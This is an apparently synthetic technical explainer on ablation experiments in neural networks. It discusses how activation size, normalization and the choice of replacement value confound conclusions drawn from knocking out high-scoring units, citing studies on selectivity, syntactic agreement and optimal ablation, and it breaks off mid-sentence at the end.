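# Testing whether high-scoring units are essential: ablation experiments and norm-preserving controls

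## What an ablation test is and what it can show

In an ablation test, a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again on the same inputs, and measures how much worse it does. Disabling the part is called *ablation*, or knockout, and the part is called a *unit*. A unit can be anything a researcher can remove on its own, from a single number inside a layer to a whole block of the network. Researchers run these tests to find the units responsible for a behaviour, to check an explanation of how a network reaches its answers, and to decide which units they can cut to make the network smaller.

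In the usual ablation test, the researcher first gives every channel in a layer an *importance score*. A channel is, for now, one of the many signals the layer outputs. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the score is usually the value of the unit's activation or of its gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with that activation. The researcher then sets the k highest-scoring channels to zero, sees accuracy fall, and concludes that those channels are essential to the task.

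Published experiments follow this plan closely. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) reports that removing units from an image classifier in order of score brought accuracy to zero after about 38 units, and that accuracy fell more slowly when rival scores set the order. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes ablating each of a language model's 1,300 recurrent units separately, then jointly ablating the one to ten units whose individual removal had done the most damage. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) states that a large drop in performance means the unit is by itself very important to the task.

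The drop is real, but it could have several causes besides the loss of those particular channels, including the size of their activations. Many scores rise with activation size, so the top k channels are often simply the largest, and zeroing them removes a lot of signal regardless of what it encoded. As *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) puts it, "Ablation rewards size". *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) similarly warns that comparing a channel much larger than its neighbours with a randomly chosen one confuses the effect of which channel is removed with the effect of its size. If size alone does damage, judging scores by how fast accuracy falls will favour whichever score selects the largest activations.

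Later layers may also fail because the ablation gives them an input unlike any that arose in training, or because the network is especially sensitive to changes at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks of an image model and then made scrambled changes of the same size at the same points. The scrambled changes did almost the same damage, and some positions were several times more sensitive than others to a change of a given size. The number of deletions can also matter. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that deleting k arbitrary directions (a direction is a fixed weighted mix of channels) can do damage on its own, and in one task the harm from random deletions began to climb once k passed 32. All of these effects can occur in a single experiment, and the fall in accuracy doesn't show how much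 each contributed.

### Activations, channels, neurons and heads

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each layer turns the previous list into a new one. The numbers computed for a given input are *activations*, and the list at one point in the network is an *activation vector*. A *neuron* is one entry of such a list, usually a weighted sum of the previous list's entries passed through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

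Image networks often have convolutional layers, which output a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. A *channel* is a whole feature map in these networks and one coordinate of the activation vector in others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses "unit" for both neurons and feature maps, and most later work on ablation uses it similarly.

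Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector per token, which every layer updates by addition. This running total is the *residual stream*. Each layer holds an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector of each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream as a sum, which in simplified notation is

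h = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + …

Here h₀ is the vector that represents the input token, and A₁ and M₁ are the vectors that the first layer's attention module and MLP add to the stream. Each A is the sum of the outputs of *attention heads*, small modules that work in parallel. A head computes a weight for each token position, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result.

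Ablating a head therefore deletes one term from a sum. It also changes the later terms, because each depends on the total so far. Removing a head in layer 1, for example, changes A₂ and M₂.

An MLP expands its input vector into a much longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. These hidden entries are the neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are natural units to rank and remove. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing comparable singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, where a concept may lie along any direction. Ranking single residual-stream channels can therefore miss what a combination of many channels encodes.

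The size of an activation vector is its *norm*, or length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries,

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²).

The vector (3, 4, 12) has norm 13. Ablating a single channel by setting it to zero reduces the norm to 5 if the channel is the 12, but only to about 12.6 if it is the 3.

### Normalization layers

Networks usually rescale their activations at many points. Three rescaling rules are common, and which one a network uses matters a good deal in an ablation test.

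*LayerNorm*, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, takes the activation vector a for one input, subtracts the mean μ of its entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ (aᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The gains gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are constants that the network learned in training. *RMSNorm*, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the mean and divides by the root mean square:

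RMSNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ aᵢ / RMS(a), with RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²) / n)

The root mean square of a vector is its norm divided by √n, so RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length before it applies the gains. Doubling every entry of *a* therefore does not change the output.

*BatchNorm* looks across examples instead of across channels. During training it computes, for each channel separately, a mean and a standard deviation over a small batch of examples. At test time it uses stored averages of these statistics, as *Batch Renormalization* (2017) sets out:

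BatchNorm at test time: y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

with μ, σ, γ and β all constant. *Batch Normalization* (2015) notes that with fixed statistics the step is a plain linear transform.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm recompute their scale for every input, whereas BatchNorm at test time uses stored statistics. If a researcher zeroes a large channel just before an RMSNorm layer, the divisor shrinks and every surviving channel comes out larger, so an ablation meant to remove one channel changes all of them. Under BatchNorm, the other channels keep their scaling, but the stored statistics still describe the intact network, so the layer doesn't bring a shifted signal back into range. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equation for the residual stream because, for a fixed input, it is little more than multiplication by one number, but an ablation can change that number.

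### Four claims

"This unit matters" can mean several things, and the evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a ladder from the theory of causation, on which observing that two things go together is one rung and changing one to see whether the other changes is a higher one. For ablation of ranked units it helps to split the higher rung further:

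1. The unit's activity correlates with the behaviour. A score computed from activations on task inputs can support this before anyone removes anything.
2. Removing the unit does harm. The ablation itself supports this.
3. Removing it does more harm than removing a fair comparison. For this the experimenter has to run controls: the same ablation on other units, or a scrambled change of the same size.
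4. The harm is specific to the behaviour. This needs the same ablation, with the same controls, measured on other tasks.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example of correlation. Suppose the activations at some layer predict well whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode something else that drives both those activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not affect the refusal. Ablation avoids this problem because the researcher changes the activations and observes the result. That result is still the effect of one particular change, with one replacement value, on one set of inputs.

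Comparing an ablation with random removals helps show whether its effect is specific to the chosen units. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that zeroing 140 illusion-sensitive channels cut the network's internal measure of a visual illusion by 43.8 percent. Over 500 random draws of 140 channels from the same layer, the mean cut was 4.7 percent, with a 95 percent range from −21.4 to +28.2 (negative values mean the measure increased). The chosen channels still stand out (p = 0.008). (The reported z-score of 2.70 fits a cut nearer 39 percent than 43.8, but this discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.) The random draws matched the chosen channels in number and layer but not in activation size, so if illusion-sensitive channels also tend to have large activations, that could explain some of the effect. *From Concept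 Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control for that case, in which the random set grows until its contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm as that of the tested set.

Top-ranked units do not always pass an ablation test. *Calibrated concept profiles* used a score to select a set of neurons for each of 16 constructs. At the end of training, only 8 of those sets did more damage when ablated than any of 320 random sets with the same number of neurons.

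Specificity needs a different measurement. If removing a unit lowers an image classifier's accuracy by two points, the damage may be spread across every class or concentrated in one. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore reports both the overall drop and the largest drop on any single class for each unit. Barez and colleagues offer a more general score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, using absolute values throughout. If an ablation reduces performance by 20 points on the target and 5 on each of two controls, the score is 20/30, or 0.67. Equal damage to all three would give 0.33, so interpreting the score requires knowing the number of controls. In Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, five attention heads passed the earlier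 comparison but failed on specificity.

### Necessity and sufficiency

To call a unit essential is to claim that it is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. A unit is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues score both properties. The necessity score is the share of performance that is lost when the researcher ablates the chosen units, so a fall from 80 percent accuracy to 20 percent scores 0.75. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything except those units. Guessing limits the necessity score. A classifier with ten equally common classes gets 10 percent right by chance, so a fall from 80 percent to pure guessing scores 0.875 rather than 1.

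Zeroing the top k channels tests only whether they are necessary. A test of sufficiency keeps the top k and removes the rest. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, zeroed all components outside a proposed circuit and checked whether the circuit still reproduced the behaviour. This changes the model much more than removing a few heads does, so a circuit may fail the test because it is operating under such abnormal conditions.

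If either of two units in a network can produce the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so ablating just one of them does no harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature the network really uses can look dispensable for this reason, and that findings of necessity and sufficiency hold relative to the interventions and contexts the researcher tried. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance, and that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

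A claim of necessity must also specify whether the network needs the unit or the information in it. In Jiang's example, a network stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y), and an experimenter deletes the first copy. If the later layers use that copy, performance collapses even though the second copy still holds the value. This shows that the network needed the first coordinate, but it doesn't test whether the network needed the value. Jiang found this pattern in a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets nest. Deleting the direction from which a simple classifier had read the depth reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a new classifier trained on the altered activations read the depth as perfectly as before.

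An ablation can also make information seem unused when the model relies on it. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model (a kind of sequence model) to track whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones. Deleting the single direction reduced performance by only 0.02 percent, which suggests that the model didn't use it. Jiang then kept removing directions to find a subspace whose removal would prevent any linear classifier from reading the answer. Erasing that subspace eliminated almost all of the model's performance.

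## Why a high importance score does not show that a unit is needed

An importance score describes a unit in the intact network, so it is only a prediction of how the network will perform without that unit. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize work on single neurons for tending to assume, without testing, that a neuron's properties matter to the network's behaviour. Some scores do predict well how much removing a unit harms performance, but this may be because they reflect the size of the unit's activations, which affects some scores more than others.

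### How size enters the common scores

In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation on every input. If its outgoing weights are also halved, the next layer receives the same input as before, provided that no normalization layer stands in between. The network's outputs and the damage from zeroing the neuron are then unchanged, so a score that changes depends on something that makes no difference to the network.

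*Mean absolute activation* averages the size of a unit's activation over N inputs:

sᵢ = (|aᵢ(x₁)| + … + |aᵢ(x_N)|) / N

This change doubles the score, so a researcher could repeat it to move any active neuron to the top of the ranking without altering what the network does.

*Weight norm*, a common score for deciding which units to cut from a network, adds up the absolute values of the weights that feed the unit:

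‖wᵢ‖₁ = |wᵢ₁| + |wᵢ₂| + …

Weight norm also doubles, but in trained networks it predicts damage better than many other scores. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compared several scores in AlexNet, an image classifier, and only high weight norm went with larger losses of overall accuracy. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe weight norm as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance, and suggest that the map's magnitude may determine its importance. If so, a ranking by weight norm can predict the damage from an ablation quite well while revealing little about what the units encode.

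*Class selectivity* compares a unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, μ_max, with its mean activation on all other classes, μ_other:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

With ReLU activations, which are never negative, the result runs from 0 (the same average response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). Doubling all of a unit's activations doesn't change the result, because the factor of two cancels. A unit that averages 0.02 on one class and zero on the others therefore scores 1, while a unit that averages 20 on one class and 10 on the others scores 0.33. Some researchers instead use the plain difference μ_max − μ_other, which doubles when the activations double.

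*Probe weight* comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained probes to read properties such as a word's part of speech from translation and language models, and ranked neurons by the absolute value of their weights θ. The probe minimizes

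−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Without the two penalty terms, doubling a neuron's activation would halve its weight, so the score would favour neurons with small activations. The penalties have the opposite effect, because a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have any influence, and large weights are penalised. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training the probe removes both effects.

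A probe's weights also reflect which units are useful to a new classifier, and the network's own later layers may not use those units. On English part-of-speech tagging, the probe of the translation model reached 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.6 percent for always guessing each word's most frequent tag. Much of the information the probe used may have been the identity of the word.

*Activation times gradient* multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the loss L, the number that training tries to make small:

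sᵢ = |aᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ|

Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights also halves its gradient, so the product of activation and gradient does not change. Activation size still affects how different units rank, because if two units have equal gradients, the one with the larger activation ranks higher.

### What zeroing a unit tests

Activation times gradient is, up to its sign, an estimate of the damage from zeroing the unit. Write L(a) for the loss as a function of one unit's activation a on a given input, and change the activation by an amount δ. Taylor's theorem gives

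L(a + δ) = L(a) + δ L′(a) + ½ δ² L″(a) + …

where L′(a) is the gradient ∂L/∂a and L″(a) is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Zeroing the unit means choosing δ = −a. If the later terms are small,

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a · ∂L/∂a

Zeroing a unit with activation 2 and gradient −0.3 should raise the loss by about 0.6, while zeroing one with activation 2 and gradient +0.3 should lower it by about 0.6. Because the score takes an absolute value, it ranks the two units equally, even though the network would do better without the second.

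When a researcher ranks units by this score and zeroes the top ones, the experiment tests the score's own prediction. A large drop in performance shows that the estimate was accurate enough to rank the units roughly correctly, which is useful for pruning. It is weak evidence about what the units encode, because the formula doesn't measure that. Suppose a channel has the value 8 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but if later layers rely on that constant, the channel can have a high score and zeroing it can greatly reduce performance. Replacing the channel with its mean would do no damage, so the conclusion also depends on the replacement value.

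For a ranking by activation size, it is easy to calculate how much more signal the ablation removes. Zeroing a set S of channels moves the activation vector by a distance of

√(sum of aᵢ² over the channels in S)

and no choice of k channels makes this distance larger than the k largest do. Take a layer of 1,000 channels in which ten have activations of size 20 and the rest have size 1. Zeroing the ten large channels moves the vector by √4000, or about 63. Ten channels picked at random will usually include none of the large ones, in which case the distance is √10, or about 3.2. If every channel had a gradient of the same size, the predicted effect of zeroing a large channel would be twenty times that of a small one, whatever each encoded.

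The estimate is also least reliable for large activations, because the next term in the series, ½a²L″(a), grows with the square of a. The estimate can also be too low. When a classifier is confident and correct, the loss is nearly flat and every gradient is close to zero, so activation times gradient gives every unit a low score, even though zeroing one of them might still change the answer.

### The dispute over class selectivity

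Class selectivity cancels out size, so ablating selective units seems a fairer test of whether a unit's content predicts the harm from losing it. Researchers have run this test many times since 2018, with conflicting results.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for images in a thousand classes (ImageNet). The researchers zeroed one unit at a time and compared the change in loss on test images with the unit's selectivity. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that both put the units in the same order. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network,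 removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry some information about many classes.

The same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One unit in a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will tend to be large even if the damage falls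 on classes by chance, so these results need to be compared with the effect of removing random directions in the same layer. Removing a random direction produced a smaller drop in the worst-affected class than removing a real unit did.

Selectivity did weakly predict this narrower kind of damage. Barrett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value between a unit's selectivity and its worst single-class drop, but also that many highly selective units were unimportant even by this measure.

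Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead of ablating anything. They added a term to the loss,

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, setting α to −1 cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and *raised* test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity did harm at every strength they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. A network might have met the new requirement by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so the researchers also looked for the most selective combination they could find. Its selectivity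 fell as well.

These results show that an image network can learn its task with much less selectivity than it would normally develop, but an ordinary trained network may still need its selective units, because its later layers learned to work with those units present. Ablation can test whether the trained network needs them. Leavitt and Morcos are right that it can't test whether the network could have learned the task with less selectivity.

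Work on language produced a similar disagreement. Dalvi and colleagues zeroed a growing percentage of neurons from the top or bottom of their rankings and measured how much translation quality or word prediction declined. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found otherwise in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, which examined the "sentiment neuron", a neuron in a recurrent language model that was well known because it appeared to track whether a review was positive or negative. Removing it barely affected how well a classifier labeled sentiment, and sometimes improved the results. A classifier using 100 random neurons did better than one using the sentiment neuron.

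The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Dalvi and colleagues removed whole groups of neurons, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed one and left the classifier all the others to read from. Donnelly and Roegiest also compared the sentiment neuron with a hundred random neurons. The result shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the model, but not how the sentiment neuron compares with another single neuron. And because they measured a separate classifier's accuracy, their results reveal little about whether the language model itself uses the neuron to predict text.

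Dalvi and colleagues tested some of their rankings by zeroing neurons only in the input to the probe. A drop in the probe's performance confirms that it used its most heavily weighted inputs, which is almost guaranteed. Only zeroing neurons inside the translation or language model tests whether the model depends on them.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image networks. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and average activation. Selectivity here was the plain difference in mean activation between the target class and the other classes. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

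Probes did best on units with extreme selectivity in either direction, including units that respond to almost everything *except* the target class. Zeroing units of this last kind had no effect on recognizing the target. The first-order estimate suggests that this is because their activations are probably already near zero on images of the target class, so zeroing them changes very little. A probe can still use those low activations to identify the class.

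The groups that did the most damage when zeroed were both the most selective and the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing such a group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for images of bookcases. Hayne and colleagues conclude that selectivity and activation size together predict damage better than selectivity alone. They propose that earlier studies found weak effects because they averaged over units with very different activation sizes. But activation size alone could also explain the result, since zeroing the most active group removes the most signal and the experiment had no control matched for size.

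### Syntactic agreement in language models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a comparison with random units can depend on the details of the ablation. The study tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

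Their units were the coordinates of the residual stream after every layer, 76,800 of them in the smallest model, GPT2-XL. They scored each unit with a Welch t-statistic on the absolute values of its activations at the last token:

t = (m_g − m_u) / √(s_g²/n_g + s_u²/n_u)

Here m, s² and n are the mean, the variance and the number of sentences, and g and u mark grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers selected the top 1 percent of units using half of the pairs, ablated them, and measured accuracy on the other half, so quirks of the test sentences could not affect which units were selected. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units, in four different draws.

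The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Units ablated | Replacement value | Top-ranked units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Zeroing the top-ranked 1 percent of units did, on average, about four and a half times as much damage as zeroing a random 1 percent. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. Without Gemma and Mistral, the two models with the largest effects, the average would be 3.9 points.

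Under mean ablation, removing the top-ranked units still did more harm than removing random units, but only by a factor of about 1.35 (a drop of 7.88 points versus 5.82). Almost all of the change from zero ablation was in the random units, whose removal had caused a drop of only 1.68 points.

The explanation is probably the mean that the researchers used. Mean ablation usually sets each unit to its own average, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed a single average over all units in all layers and set every ablated unit to that. In five of the models this average was extremely close to zero, so mean ablation was nearly the same as zero ablation, and the damage the two caused to the various phenomena correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT2-XL, where the average was often well away from zero, and 0.766 in Gemma.

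If the five models hardly changed, the extra damage from random units must come from these two. An average increase of 4.14 points across seven models means a total of 29 points from the two. Setting many ordinary units to a value they do not normally take could well do that much harm. The mean-ablation result adds little independent support for the zero-ablation result, because it repeats that result in five models and introduces a different disturbance in the other two.

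The study does check whether units were selected merely for having large activations. The researchers randomly split grammatical sentences into two groups, labelled one "ungrammatical", and selected the top units from each half of the data. The two selections overlapped by only 1.03 percent, compared with 63 to 95 percent for real phenomena. They argue that units with unusually large activations would have appeared in both selections. But a t-statistic divides by the spread of a unit's own activations, which largely cancels out their size, so with random labels a unit with large activations is little more likely to score high than one with small activations. The overlap would therefore be low whether or not the units selected for real phenomena have large activations.

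High overlap means that the score selects much the same units in fresh sentences. But across the 67 phenomena, there was no significant relation between the stability of the selected units and the damage from removing them.

### Why the findings differ

Studies disagree partly because they use "selectivity" for different scores. Hayne and colleagues' score grows with a unit's activations, while the ratio in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* does not, so a unit can rank high on one and low on the other. What a unit is selective for also matters. Leavitt and Morcos mention work by Ukita in which ablating units selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating unselective ones. A network may need to detect edges before it can recognize anything, whereas an early-layer unit that favours one class may be of little use.

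The comparison between selective and random channels can even reverse with depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, zeroed channels in a 50-layer ImageNet network, either in order of selectivity or in random order. In the first three of the network's four main stages, removing random channels did more damage than removing the most selective ones. Removing the selective channels did more damage in the last stage, as one would expect, since that stage comes just before the network outputs a class.

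Pooling units from every layer can mislead. In the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, selectivity rose with depth while the damage from an ablation fell. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and the later ones showed no relation. The grammar study faces a similar risk if its top-ranked units cluster in certain layers. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, they found that units for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. They matched their random units to the top-ranked ones in number, but report no matching by layer or activation size.

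A selective unit in a trained network may also be left over from earlier in training, when the network did need it. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity rises steeply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then falls in all but the network's last stage. Removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later. Discouraging selectivity from the start impaired the finished network, but discouraging it from the fifth epoch on made little difference.

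Some measures of damage are more sensitive than others. When one class out of 365 loses 23 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points, and gains in other classes may hide even that. Hayne and colleagues scored each ablation on the class that defined the groups, which makes a specific effect much easier to see. An experimenter who uses only a broad measure may dismiss a specialized unit. Searching hundreds of classes for the worst result can reveal such a unit, but the baseline then needs the same search.

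Removing units one at a time also tends to understate their importance when other units can compensate for the loss. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study by Amjad and colleagues that reproduced the 2018 finding for single units, then removed units cumulatively and found evidence that selectivity was beneficial. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing the five units whose loss most harmed a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. Because the researchers chose those units by the damage their removal caused, the experiment shows that small groups can be essential to a class, but not that the researchers could have identified them using any score.

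Large groups bring the opposite difficulty, because ablating many random units also does substantial damage. In the grammar study, ablating 5 percent of units instead of 1 percent doubled the damage from top-ranked units but multiplied the damage from random ones by more than seven. The gap between them shrank from 5.93 points to 2.45, even though the absolute drop was the largest in the study.

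## How to remove a unit, and what removal does to the size of the signal

To ablate a unit, a researcher has to replace its output with another number, because the next layer still takes the unit as an input. Most of the experiments described so far used zero. But some units are almost never near zero, so zeroing them introduces an unusual value as well as removing information. The replacement also determines how much the activation vector shrinks or grows, and in a transformer the next normalization layer then rescales every other channel.

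### Four replacement values

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on input x, μ its mean over many inputs and σ² its variance. Researchers use four main replacements:

- *zero ablation*: a(x) becomes 0
- *mean ablation*: a(x) becomes μ
- *resample ablation*: a(x) becomes a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random
- *optimal ablation*: a(x) becomes a\*, the constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation. If M(x) is the output of the intact network and M(x; a) its output with the unit held at a, then

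a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(M(x; a), M(x)) over inputs x

No formula gives a\* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The loss compares the ablated network's output with the intact network's output rather than with the correct answers, so an ablation that improves accuracy still counts as a change.

None of these replacements depends on the current input, so none carries information about it. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that holding a neuron at a constant is the same as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. Zero ablation leaves those biases unchanged, while mean ablation adds the neuron's average contribution to them.

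The *displacement* is the distance between the activation vector before and after the intervention. For a single unit it is the difference between the old value and the new one. Its average square follows from the definitions of mean and variance:

| Replacement | What it keeps of the unit | Average squared displacement | Average squared value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | σ² + μ² | 0 |
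| Mean | the average | σ² | μ² |
| Resample | the average and the usual spread | 2σ² | σ² + μ² |
| Optimal | a constant that suits later layers | σ² + (a\* − μ)² | a\*² |

Among replacements that ignore the input, the mean gives the smallest average squared displacement of the activations. Resampling doubles that displacement but preserves the unit's typical size. Zeroing moves the activations further than resampling does whenever the mean is larger than the standard deviation. For a unit with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, the average squared displacement is 50 under zero ablation, 2 under resampling and 1 under mean ablation.

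### A six-channel example

Suppose a layer's activation vector on some input is x = (8, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1). Its squared norm is 88, so its norm is √88, or 9.38. Zeroing the first channel removes 64, or 73 percent, of the squared norm and leaves a norm of √24, or 4.90. Zeroing the last channel instead leaves a norm of 9.33. The *state norm* is the norm of the whole vector after the intervention.

Suppose the vector enters an RMSNorm layer, which divides it by its root mean square. The root mean square is 3.83 for the intact vector and 2 once the first channel is removed, so the *survivors* (the channels left in place) come out 3.83/2, or 1.915, times as large. Ignoring the learned gains, they go from (0.78, 0.78, 0.52, 0.26, 0.26) to (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5).

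The table adds two more replacements for the first channel, assuming its mean is 7 and its value on a randomly drawn input is 5.

| Intervention | Displacement | State norm | Factor applied to survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First channel set to 0 | 8 | 4.90 | 1.915 |
| First channel set to its mean, 7 | 1 | 8.54 | 1.098 |
| First channel resampled as 5 | 3 | 7.00 | 1.340 |
| Last channel set to 0 | 1 | 9.33 | 1.006 |

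If a score ranks the first channel highest and a random draw picks the last, the usual experiment compares zeroing one with zeroing the other. One ablation moves the vector eight times as far as the other and nearly doubles the values of the remaining channels. It could easily do more damage even if neither channel encoded anything useful.

With LayerNorm, zeroing the first channel also changes the mean that the layer subtracts, from 3 to 1.67. The two channels with value 3 equal the original mean, so LayerNorm turns them into 0 before the ablation but into 1.21 after it. The other channels would remain unchanged under BatchNorm with stored statistics, or if the channel were zeroed just after the normalization layer instead of just before it.

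Resampling can also shrink the remaining channels. If the drawn value were 12 instead of 5, the state norm would rise to 12.96 and RMSNorm would scale those channels down by more than a quarter. Over many inputs, increases and decreases in the norm partly cancel, whereas zeroing a channel can only reduce the norm.

### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a unit's value does damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* is harm from the new value itself, which may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only deletion is relevant to whether the network needs the unit's information.

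Optimal ablation removes as much of the spoofing as any fixed value can. If a researcher instead draws the replacement at random, independently of the input, the average loss is an average of the losses that each possible value would cause as a constant, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Optimal ablation therefore never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation on the inputs used to choose a\*. Since all four methods remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

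They compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. On their account, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value, rather than from losing the information the component carried.

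The choice of ablation method also changed how the components ranked by damage. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a sentence that differs only in the names. This removes the information relevant to the task and keeps most of the rest. The damage from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the damage from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. A researcher who zeroes components may therefore identify different ones as essential than a researcher who uses another method.

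However, replacing a unit's output with a constant tuned to a narrow task can hide part of what the unit does. Suppose a head adds the same signal, "a name comes next", on every sentence in the task. The optimal constant or a mean taken over the same sentences can supply that signal, so the head will look dispensable. Zeroing the head would reveal that the model depends on it. This difference matters only if the claim is about the unit itself rather than the information in it.

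The first-order estimate described earlier can separate a unit's constant contribution from the rest. If Γ is the gradient of the measured output, zeroing the unit changes that output by roughly −aΓ, and the average over inputs is

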